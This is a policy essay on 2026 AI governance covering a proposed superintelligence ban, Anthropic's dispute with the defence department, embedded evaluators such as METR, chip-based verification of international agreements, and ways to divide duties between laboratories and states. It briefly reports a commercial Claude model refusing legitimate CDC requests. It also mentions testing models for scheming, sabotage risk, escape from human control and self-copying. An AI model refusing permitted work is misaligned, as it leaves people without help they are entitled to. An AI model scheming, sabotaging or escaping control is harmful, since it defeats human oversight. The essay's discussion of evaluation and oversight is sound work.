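On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that went well beyond anything the executives had proposed. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The department would have Cabinet rank, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

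The industry's main objection to a national pause is that Chinese developers could overtake American ones and endanger national security. Amodei's essay of 12 September had already raised this objection, and Sacks and others in Silicon Valley made the same point more bluntly that day. The objection is stronger against the bill than against pacing, because a permanent ban would eventually erase any American lead and Congress cannot stop laboratories in China. It is much weaker if China agrees to a similar limit, or if superintelligence would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else.

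The bill's definition is also hard to apply. "Human cognitive ability" could mean that of an average person or of the best expert in each field, and models already outperform most people at many tasks. An engineer facing prison would need to know which standard applies. The second half of the definition describes the danger better, but nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity.

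Some of the industry's staff support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says that "we shouldn't be playing such games", and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who favours a ban for the foreseeable future. Because executives and researchers do not all agree, it is misleading to speak of what "the laboratories" will accept.

Amodei's proposal would also let the government block training, internal use or release, but it differs from the Sanders bill in what happens if officials do nothing. The bill would keep work paused until the new department had written its rules, while Amodei's principles would let a company continue training unless an agency intervened. Because governments have moved slowly on AI, this difference may matter more than the wording of either proposal.

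### Mandate and knowledge

The case for the government's authority starts from its mandate, since voters can remove a president who uses AI badly in a war, but not the head of a private company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, applies this to suppliers in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

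The companies' claim to decide rests on their knowledge of the models, which supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons much better than its limit on surveillance. Whether Claude would make fatal mistakes in an autonomous weapon is partly an engineering question, and Anthropic's staff know how the model fails. But the department also has relevant knowledge, because it tests each model before installing it and knows the conditions in which soldiers would use it. How much surveillance Americans should live under is a political question, and training a language model gives an executive no special authority to answer it.

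But the department shares its mandate with Congress, which writes the surveillance laws. If Amodei is right that those laws are out of date, Hegseth's "all lawful uses" clause would let officials do things that legislators never considered. The clause came from a memorandum, not a vote in Congress. Congress, the elected body with the best claim to decide on surveillance, had not yet done so. A laboratory's refusal is therefore easier to defend if it lasts only until Congress decides than if it is permanent.

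Each side also has an interest in the outcome. The laboratory wants revenue and a reputation for safety, while the department wants a useful weapon and freedom from outside control. Berkowitz observes that legislators had noticed before the midterm elections that they could win support by cracking down on AI. These interests are a reason to require whoever decides to publish a justification that somebody else can check, though they don't show which side is right.

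### May a company be stricter than the law?

A laboratory, like other businesses, can usually choose what to sell and on what terms, and even the government accepted that Anthropic could refuse. The courts disagreed about what consequences the government could impose on Anthropic for refusing.

A shared restraint framework could settle such disagreements by treating the agreed limit as a minimum. Any laboratory could be stricter if it published its own limit in advance and applied it to all customers of the same kind. A government that disliked the limit could buy elsewhere and keep the product out of systems where the limit would cause trouble, but it could not penalise the company's unrelated business the way Hegseth's announcement did. If it could, companies would learn that the safest policy is to have no limits beyond the legal minimum.

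Stricter safeguards are not always safer, however. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, apparently because its ordinary safeguards did not take account of the agency's work. Anthropic resolved the problem with the government and its partners. A framework would need a quick way to resolve such cases, preferably agreed before an epidemic.

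The advice to buy elsewhere also assumes that another supplier exists. Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had many other suppliers. If every frontier laboratory adopted the same limit, he would have none, and a private agreement would work like a law that nobody had voted for. Coordination makes restraint more effective by removing the government's alternatives, which also weakens the companies' right to decide alone.

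In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026), Philippe Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that the leading companies should first agree on limits and on how to verify them, and then take the agreement to governments in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and elsewhere. This would partly solve the problem by using the companies' knowledge at the start and the governments' mandate at the end. Karpf's objection would still apply to the first draft, so governments would need their own experts to tell them when a limit was too lenient. A joint limit could also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless a legislature had confirmed it.

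### Must it obey an order to loosen a limit?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on it. The act lets the government require a company to accept certain orders and fill them before others. But the regulations normally allow a supplier to reject such an order if the customer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Whether a ban on two military uses counts as a regular term is untested. If Congress passed a clear statute requiring the company to remove the ban, the company would have to comply, persuade a court that the statute was unconstitutional, or stop selling the product.

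One old exception is that a government's wishes do not excuse a supplier who knowingly assists in a war crime. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two German businessmen to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps, knowing it was being used to kill people. The exception would rarely help an AI company, which usually cannot know what a customer will do with a general-purpose model.

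Orders to loosen a limit can also require very different things of a laboratory. Dropping a contract term takes no engineering, and the department already had the model. Retraining Claude without its safeguards would require Anthropic's researchers to build something they considered dangerous, and they could resign. A framework could leave both kinds of order mostly to national law, as long as the result stayed within the agreed limit.

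An order to go past the agreed limit would need a different rule, because it could endanger other countries. The framework would have to forbid governments from giving such an order and give the laboratory the right to refuse it. If the laboratory obeyed, the training run would probably count as the state's own act under the rule on instructions in the law of state responsibility, and the state would have broken its promise to the other countries. A refusal would protect the agreement from the government that had signed it, but the right to refuse would offer little protection in a country whose courts cannot rule against the government.

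The two sides may also disagree about whether a model has reached the limit. Until somebody decides, the stricter view should probably apply, since a laboratory can release a model later but cannot recall its weights. Without a time limit, though, this rule would let a company win any argument by prolonging it, and in wartime the delay could lead to deaths. Anthropic's case in Washington took more than six months from petition to judgment, although the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court had agreed to expedite it. A framework would need a tribunal that could examine secret evidence and rule within days, and a deadline after which the stricter view would lapse if the tribunal had not ruled.

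## How would anyone know that each party is keeping its part?

For a tribunal to rule within days on whether a model had reached an agreed limit, somebody would need to have gathered the evidence already. Some of that evidence concerns whether the laboratory stays below the limit, runs the tests it promised and stops when it should. The rest concerns whether the state makes its laboratories obey and refrains from running a hidden project of its own. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic can help check the laboratory but can do almost nothing to check the state, because a defence ministry's secret project would be somewhere else.

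### Who looks inside a laboratory

Employees see the most of what a laboratory does. When Anthropic wrote a report in 2025 on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, its Alignment Stress-Testing Team drafted an internal review, and METR saw the review unredacted. A team like this can ask for almost any record and question colleagues directly, but its members depend on the company for their salaries and careers.

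Outside auditors do a defined job and see what the company agrees to show them. In September 2026 METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research before its release. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten working days of access to the model. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

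In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), explains what external testing usually misses. Outsiders have usually examined the finished model shortly before release, by which time the company may have been using it internally for months. They also learn little about the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every copy in use. Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill both gaps.

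| Checker | What it sees | Who pays | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control team | Nearly everything | The laboratory | Management and, under the White House Accord, independent directors |
| Outside auditor | What the contract allows | Usually the laboratory | The laboratory's directors, sometimes the public |
| Embedded evaluator | Much of what an employee sees | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no payment | The public, after redactions |

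### What Anthropic's evaluators have done so far

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after Amodei's September essay. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's staff will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

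*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company pays its evaluator, Accenture, directly, although Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions, which Accenture appears to fail, is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines.

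METR, a nonprofit, has fewer commercial ties. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, though it can make them remove certain sensitive details.

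The first large result appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR began work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, so it did most of the work before the new access began. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. The evaluators also examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, but they did not ask to try those models.

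Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

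This uncertainty matters for any limit on self-improvement. Suppose laboratories had agreed not to exceed twice the historical rate until they had passed a safety test. After eleven weeks with unusually good access, METR could not have said whether Anthropic was above or below that limit, though it could have said with some confidence that Anthropic was below five times the historical rate. A usable limit therefore needs either a more precise measure or a rule for cases where the range of the estimate includes the limit.

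Readers can check little of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least tell readers this, and it described the important redactions in general terms. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. McCandlish has a point, since publishing methods for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

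METR had worked under stricter terms before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the October review they wrote for METR.

| METR's publication | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Edit the text | METR approved the final wording |
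| Review of misalignment risks, October | Veto or redact it | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
| Assessment of AI research, November | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

Anthropic redacted the most under the terms that gave it the least power to redact. This is probably because the October reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had seen far more information that a competitor would want. If so, reviewers with better access will keep producing reports that outsiders are less able to check.

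METR's main finding is also a weak test of its independence, because Amodei had already said publicly that AI was speeding up AI research. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence. In May METR (2026) said publicly that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.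 None of these findings forced Anthropic to stop anything, so nobody yet knows how it would treat an evaluator whose finding did.

### Are they like bank supervisors?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is fair as far as access goes. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have long worked inside the largest national banks, where they read internal documents and question employees.

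Karpf objects that those supervisors have legal powers, and he is right that this changes the job. A bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Their agency can order it to stop a dangerous practice, remove its executives and impose fines that can exceed $2 million a day for the worst violations. METR and Accenture can do none of these things. Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

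Who pays matters less than Karpf suggests. National banks also pay for their own supervision, through fees to the regulator, but the law requires them to pay, so a bank that dislikes its examiners' findings cannot cut their budget or hire friendlier ones. Anthropic could cut Accenture's budget or replace it with a friendlier evaluator. If frontier laboratories had to pay a levy, and a public body distributed it among evaluators, most of this problem would disappear even though the money came from the same companies.

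Legal backing would also help with the redactions. American bank examiners report mainly to their agency and keep most of their findings confidential, so they can write down what they saw without revealing it to the bank's rivals. METR reports to the public, so it has to leave out the company's secrets. If a government agency had a right to the full report, it could check METR's reasoning while the public read the redacted version.

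Supervisors do not always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time.

Those supervisors at least knew how to measure a bank's capital and its exposure to rising interest rates. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial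 remedy, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each one, then publishes the result. Under an agreed capability limit, one such claim would be that the model is below the limit.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes protections that would give evaluators some of a supervisor's security without a supervisor's powers. Evaluators would have direct access to the company's board, so that managers could not filter bad news. Companies could make redactions only within a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security and intellectual property. Companies could not sue evaluators for reaching unflattering conclusions, and evaluators would not lose their funding over them. A company could still refuse all of this unless a law required it.

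Every additional insider is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. An evaluator that works inside several laboratories would hold secrets from all of them and would need correspondingly strong security.

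### Checking a state

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. They assume that both governments badly want the agreement to work, but that each must still guard against a determined and well-funded attempt to cheat.

The oldest method is national intelligence, such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages and informants, which a state can gather without the other side's consent. In their 1972 agreements on missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union even promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But it is far easier to count missile silos from a satellite than to work out what a data centre is computing, and a government that makes an accusation may have to reveal its sources or ask others to take its word.

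Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than rely on finding secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so the chips are comparatively easy to track from the factory onwards. States would first declare how many chips they had and where. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that the chips stayed there. This could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

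A verifier who knows where the chips are still needs to know what they are being used for. A data centre could keep a record of its chips' work, and the verifier could re-run part of that work in another data centre that both sides trusted. The second data centre would have to be secure enough that neither side feared losing its secrets there, and none exists yet. Another method would limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions, but the groups could not be combined efficiently for one large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this method would need only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

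They also discuss attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip, which could confirm that the chip was doing its declared work without revealing the details. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. To compare models, each side could test the other's in a protected computing environment that runs only code both have approved. Simple versions were close to ready, though perhaps not secure enough to withstand an attack by a state.

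Interviews and whistleblower programmes need the least technology and can reveal things that counting chips would not, such as an order to skip a test. In 1986 a technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme, and Israel imprisoned him for 18 years. An AI agreement that relied on whistleblowers would need to promise them protection, but a government running a hidden project is the least likely to keep that promise.

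| Method | Readiness | Cost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | In use now | None by consent, but sharing evidence may expose sources |
| Declarations | Ready once states agree what to declare | Low; reveals the number and location of chips |
| On-site inspection | Ready, given access | Moderate; inspectors see the buildings and equipment |
| Limits on data flow between chips | Fairly close; small changes to hardware | Moderate; physical access but no code |
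| Re-running declared work | Needs a data centre both sides trust | High unless that data centre is secure |
| Location or activity checks built into chips | Needs development and better security | Low if the devices work as intended |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready; long precedent | Potentially high; people may know anything |

The readiness column mostly follows Scher and Thiergart, who concluded that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They also found that more access can often replace missing technology. The methods available today are the most intrusive, so a state that wants to protect its secrets has an interest in paying for that research early.

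Most of these methods suit a limit on computing power, which is the example Scher and Thiergart use. They would not show how well a model predicts text or how much of a laboratory's research it does. To verify an international limit on either, foreign inspectors would need access similar to METR's at Anthropic. Anthropic already considers some of what METR saw too sensitive for American competitors, and it is unlikely to be more willing to show it to a Chinese inspector.

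### How much a second check adds

Suppose a national regulator would detect a laboratory's breach with probability *a* and an international inspectorate with probability *b*. If the two checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the breach escapes both with probability

(1 − a)(1 − b)

If the regulator has a 60% chance of detecting a breach and the inspectorate independently has a 50% chance, both miss it 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. Together they catch 80% of breaches, more than either would alone.

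If the state is complicit, its regulator reports nothing and *a* falls to zero. The inspectorate is then the only check, and half of all breaches go undetected. The state may also obstruct the inspectors, which would raise that share.

| Situation | Regulator detects | Inspectorate detects | Breach escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do their jobs | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| State is complicit | 0% | 50% | 50% |
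| State is complicit and obstructs inspectors | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Each relies on the other | 30% | 20% | 56% |

An international check is worth most when the national one has failed. If the national regulator is honest, raising the international inspectorate's chance of detection from 50% to 70% reduces the share of violations that go undetected from 20% to 12%, a drop of 8 percentage points. If the state is complicit, the same improvement reduces it from 50% to 30%, a drop of 20 points. A government that judged the inspectorate by what it added when the regulator was honest would underfund it.

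In the last row of the table, the regulator halves its effort because the inspectorate will visit, and the inspectorate sends fewer people because the regulator is already there. Neither is cheating on the agreement, but together they miss more than half of breaches. The regulator would have missed only 40% if it had worked properly on its own. Two checks on the same duty help most when each authority works as if the other did not exist.

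The formula also fails if both authorities use the same test or the same experts. The inspectorate would then probably miss the same breaches as the regulator. In the extreme case it would catch nothing that the regulator had missed, and the escape rate would be 40% instead of 20%. Such overlap could easily happen in AI, because so few people can evaluate a frontier model. METR already examines the laboratories, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the EU's AI Office. Its help makes each body more competent, but three favourable reports that all relied on METR's methods would be closer to one independent check than to three.

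A second check also produces more false alarms. If each authority wrongly accuses an innocent laboratory 5% of the time, at least one will do so in almost 10% of cases. An accusation should therefore lead first to a closer look, such as an interview or a repeat of the disputed test by different people. To keep either authority from quietly relying on the other, each could publish a dated list of the sites it visited, the tests it ran, and any planned visits or tests it skipped.

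## Can one starting point produce duties for both companies and states?

An inspectorate's list of skipped visits is useful only if someone has decided which visits it was responsible for. Governments could negotiate each responsibility separately. A shared restraint framework would instead derive them all from one premise. Four possible premises have some support: a result that must never happen, the principle that whoever can best prevent a harm must do so, the UN's principles on business and human rights, and the environmental rule that countries have common but differentiated responsibilities.

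A single test case makes the duties of companies and states easier to compare. Suppose everyone accepts that no AI system may copy itself onto a computer without the owner's permission.

### From "this must not happen" to three duties

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement. It also calls for every provider of advanced AI to be accountable to shared thresholds. It names dangers, such as engineered pandemics, but leaves governments to choose the lines. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December.

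A red line describes a result, but a law has to specify what somebody must do. Goodin (1995), in *Responsibilities*, draws the same distinction between duties, which require actions, and responsibilities, which require results. Turning the copying rule into actions takes four steps.

1. Make the result specific. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that it may be impossible to find one person who caused the environmental harm of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but much easier to find those who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Under the copying rule, the equivalent failure might be testing a model on a machine with a route to the internet.
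2. Derive a duty to refrain. Anyone who could bring about the result must not do so. This applies to a laboratory, a defence ministry with its own model and a student who has downloaded some weights.
3. Derive a duty to ensure that others refrain. If the rule were only "do not do this", the derivation would end at the second step. But "this must not happen" demands more, because one laboratory's good conduct does not stop its rival's system from spreading. Only an actor with power over others can carry out this duty, which usually means a state, though a laboratory has some power over its contractors and customers.
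4. Derive a duty to check. A state cannot stop what it cannot see, and it needs to know that other states are stopping their laboratories too.

The last two steps depend on who has power over whom and who can get access to the evidence, which a red line does not specify. A red line can therefore establish that somebody must enforce and somebody must check, but not who. The same is true of a capability limit such as the one Pachocki proposed, which is a red line defined by a number.

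In principle, this starting point leaves few gaps. It covers internal tests, military projects and open weights, which current AI laws cover badly or not at all. Its weakness is overlap, because every state with any influence over a laboratory has the same duty to stop it. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, describes how sharing a duty in this way tends to lead to inaction. Studies of people who collapse in the street have found that a lone passer-by is more likely to help than any one person in a group of six. Each of the six takes the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong, and if the victim dies, nobody in particular is to blame.

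Miller sees two ways to settle which bystander should act. An authority, such as a police officer, can arrive and tell particular people what to do, or the bystanders may already share a norm that picks one of them. For states, the UN Security Council is the nearest equivalent to the police officer, but because of its vetoes a framework would have to rely mainly on a norm agreed beforehand.

### Whoever can best prevent the harm

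Wenar (2006), in *Responsibility and Severe Poverty*, holds that whoever can most easily avert a threat to people's basic well-being should do so, unless the burden on them would be excessive. He uses the same reasoning to explain why the law normally blames the driver behind when one car runs into the back of another. That driver can most easily prevent the collision, whereas a driver who kept watching the mirror for cars behind would be more likely to hit something in front. For the same reason, a motor boat must keep clear of a sailing ship.

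This gives plausible answers for the copying rule. A laboratory can isolate its test machines far more easily than every hospital in the world can defend itself. A state can compel a careless laboratory, which neither the hospitals nor the laboratory's rivals can do. An international body can check states more credibly than states can check each other.

But "best" can refer to effectiveness or to cost. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, quotes Miller's objection that the capacity principle, which closely resembles Wenar's, does not separate how effective an agent would be from how much it would cost that agent to act. An invented example shows why this matters. Without precautions, ten systems would escape. A laboratory could isolate its own tests for €2 million and prevent nine of the escapes. A government could run all the tests itself at a secure site for €50 million and prevent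 9.7 of them on average. The table adds the cost of prevention to the damage from the remaining escapes.

| Damage from each escape | Laboratory isolates its tests | Government runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €12 million | €53 million |
| €100 million | €102 million | €80 million |

The laboratory is the better choice to bear the duty if an escape would do less than about €69 million of damage, and the state is the better choice above that. The same principle would therefore move the duty from the laboratory to the state as models became more dangerous. That may well be right, but people who disagreed about the danger would then also disagree about who must prevent it.

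Wenar proposes fixing roles in advance. When one car hits another from behind, the rear driver is always responsible, whichever driver could more easily have prevented the crash that day, because a simple public rule lets everyone know what to do. Wenar accepts that several sets of roles may be about equally good, and thinks it matters much more that people adopt one of them. Firefighting works this way. Taxpayers provide the money, officials hire and train the firefighters, and the firefighters go into the building. Each group has the part of the duty that burdens it least.

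A laboratory in a race could invoke the exception for excessive cost by saying that stopping alone would ruin it. Wenar also observes that one can meet a responsibility either by averting the threat oneself or by making it easier for somebody else to do so. A state that imposed the copying rule on every laboratory would remove most of the cost of obeying it, and so most of the excuse for breaking it. This is probably the best argument for deriving both duties together, since the company's duty is reasonable partly because the state has done its own.

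### When the first in line does nothing

Wenar imagines a child drowning in a shallow pond while a man on a nearby bench looks on. The man should act first because he is closest. If he doesn't, the next closest person must, and that person's duty is as strong as if the man weren't there. Goodin (1988) takes a similar view of states in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, arguing that a government's special duties to its own citizens are a convenient way of dividing up duties that everyone has to everyone. People whom no state protects, such as refugees, therefore still have a claim on other states.

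This is the reasoning behind a back-up duty. If a system were copying itself from a data centre in Norway and Norway did nothing, the duty to stop it would pass to the state next best placed to do so, which might be the one where the company is based. Norway would still be bound by the duty. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that those who culpably fail to do their part are implicated in the burdens that others then have to carry, which is a good reason to let the second state recover its costs from Norway.

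Who within a state should pay is a separate question. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins 2016) defends dividing the costs according to why the state has the duty. If Norway had to act because a company there had caused the danger, the company would be the obvious one to charge, whereas the cost would more naturally fall on taxpayers if Norway had to act only because it had the best engineers.

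A chain of back-up duties can also end with no one obliged to act. Miller calls this a "protection gap", in which the victims are entitled to protection but everyone who could provide it may legitimately refuse because the burden is too great. He is writing about military intervention. The AI equivalent would be a dangerous system on the servers of a hostile nuclear power, since no other country could be expected to seize those servers. The principle of the best preventer therefore works well where duties overlap but can leave a gap in the worst cases. At that stage it requires little more of other countries than a warning, which is a small burden.

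### Protect, respect and remedy

The UN has tried to give companies and states duties from a common source, and its first attempt failed. In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft norms that would have given companies many of the same human-rights duties as governments, within each company's "sphere of influence". Governments on the UN's human rights commission declined to adopt the draft and noted that it had no legal standing. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who took over the UN's work on the subject in 2005, thought that giving companies and states much the same duties would let each shift responsibility to the other.

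The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Ruggie wrote as a replacement, give states and companies separate duties. States must protect people from abuses by companies through laws and enforcement. Companies must respect human rights, which means they should avoid causing or contributing to harm and try to prevent harm directly linked to their business. Both have a role in remedy, states by providing courts and companies by helping to repair harm they have caused. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles without a vote in June 2011.

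Under Principle 11, a company's responsibility holds whether or not the state does its part, and does not reduce what the state owes. A laboratory could not excuse an escape on the grounds that no law required isolated test machines, nor would its promises excuse the government's failure to pass such a law. Companies should also carry out "human rights due diligence", a business version of the care that states owe each other. This means assessing the risks, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action worked and reporting on it.

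The part on remedy goes further than most AI law. Under it, a laboratory whose escaped agents shut down a hospital should help the patients harmed, even if it had been careful, because its duty depends on having caused the harm.

The Guiding Principles have serious gaps, though. They create no new legal obligations, so a company's part is enforceable only where a state has put it into law. France did so in 2017 for companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. A French laboratory with 4,000 staff would be exempt however powerful its models were. The principles also concern human-rights harms, and a break-in that damaged a software firm but hurt no person would hardly count as one. International organisations appear almost only as places where governments should promote the same principles, so nobody has a duty to check the states.

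### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Environmental law offers a way to divide duties among states. Under Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration of 1992, all states share responsibility for the global environment, but those that have contributed more to the damage, and have more money and technology, should do more about it. The ozone protocol already worked this way. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person had ten extra years to comply, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them.

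For AI, every state would have to outlaw uncontrolled copying, while the countries that host frontier laboratories would also have to inspect them. An international body could pay for training and testing in countries that could not afford their own. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a mechanism of this type. Duties would depend on a country's development, technology and existing institutions, and the leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. The report bases its case partly on the fact that 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken no part in any of seven major initiatives on governing AI. Countries that had no say in the rules have some reason to resent being given an equal share of the work.

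Borrowing the idea raises two difficulties. First, companies may move to wherever the standard is lowest, as the seabed judges warned, and they can build a data centre there within a couple of years. Second, categories of countries go out of date. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave binding targets only to industrialised countries, and about a decade later China, which had none, became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide. An AI agreement could avoid both problems by attaching the heavier duties to any country that hosts a sufficiently capable model, rather than to a fixed list of countries. However, the doctrine applies to states, so a laboratory would have no duties until its government created them.

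### How the four compare

| Starting point | Laboratory | State | International body | Main gap | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | Never let a system copy itself | Refrain, and stop everyone it can | Check, if states empower it | No named enforcer or checker | Every state must stop every laboratory |
| Best preventer | Isolate tests and watch for escapes | Compel careless laboratories; step in if another state fails | Check the states | Threats too costly for anyone to stop | Few, once everyone has a fixed role |
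| Guiding Principles | Assess risks, avoid harm, help repair it | Legislate, enforce, provide courts | Promote the principles | No check on states; no enforcement without a law | Remedy |
| Differentiated responsibilities | Nothing directly | Ban copying; inspect too, if it hosts a frontier laboratory | Fund and train poorer members | Companies; countries with weak rules | Several leading states with the same heavier duties |

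None of the four is sufficient alone, but their gaps differ and they are compatible. Only the red line defines what must not happen, so it seems the right place to start. The best-preventer principle can then assign roles for achieving that aim, Principle 11 can stop companies and states from using each other's duties as an excuse to neglect their own, and differentiation can adjust the burden between countries. In this sense, one starting point can produce duties for both companies and states, but only with rules for dividing those duties, and governments would have to agree on those rules too.

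### Two proposals that begin with the actors

Some recent proposals list what each kind of actor should do without deriving those duties from a starting point. The World Internet Conference report is mainly the work of Chinese institutions, though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led it with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It gives national governments "the primary responsibility for leading and regulating" AI safety, including testing and certifying high-risk systems. International organisations, with the UN at the centre, would write standards and review whether states keep their commitments. Companies' duties would depend on their place in the supply chain, so a developer would build safety into a model and a business using it would check that it suited the purpose. All companies would disclose risks and accept audits.

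Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) consulted more than 200 experts before writing *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They ask companies to be more open about how they assess risks and to let vetted outsiders test models without the usual safety restrictions. They recommend that states support education, independent testing and smaller companies, and that international organisations raise awareness, coordinate their work and help countries pool testing resources.

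| | World Internet Conference | SIPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Build in safety, disclose, accept audits | Be more transparent, admit testers, share methods |
| States | Lead: legislate, test, certify | Support: educate, fund testing, advise |
| International organisations | Set standards and review states | Raise awareness, coordinate, pool resources |

The Chinese-led report comes closer to dividing the duty of restraint because it includes both a duty to ensure and a duty to check. It also suggests emergency protocols under which several countries could jointly suspend a risky experiment. In its list of roles, governments monitor risks, research institutions test for them and international organisations review the results, but the report does not specify who must act first when a test goes badly. Giving governments "primary responsibility" could also weaken the companies' duties unless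 it came with something like Principle 11.

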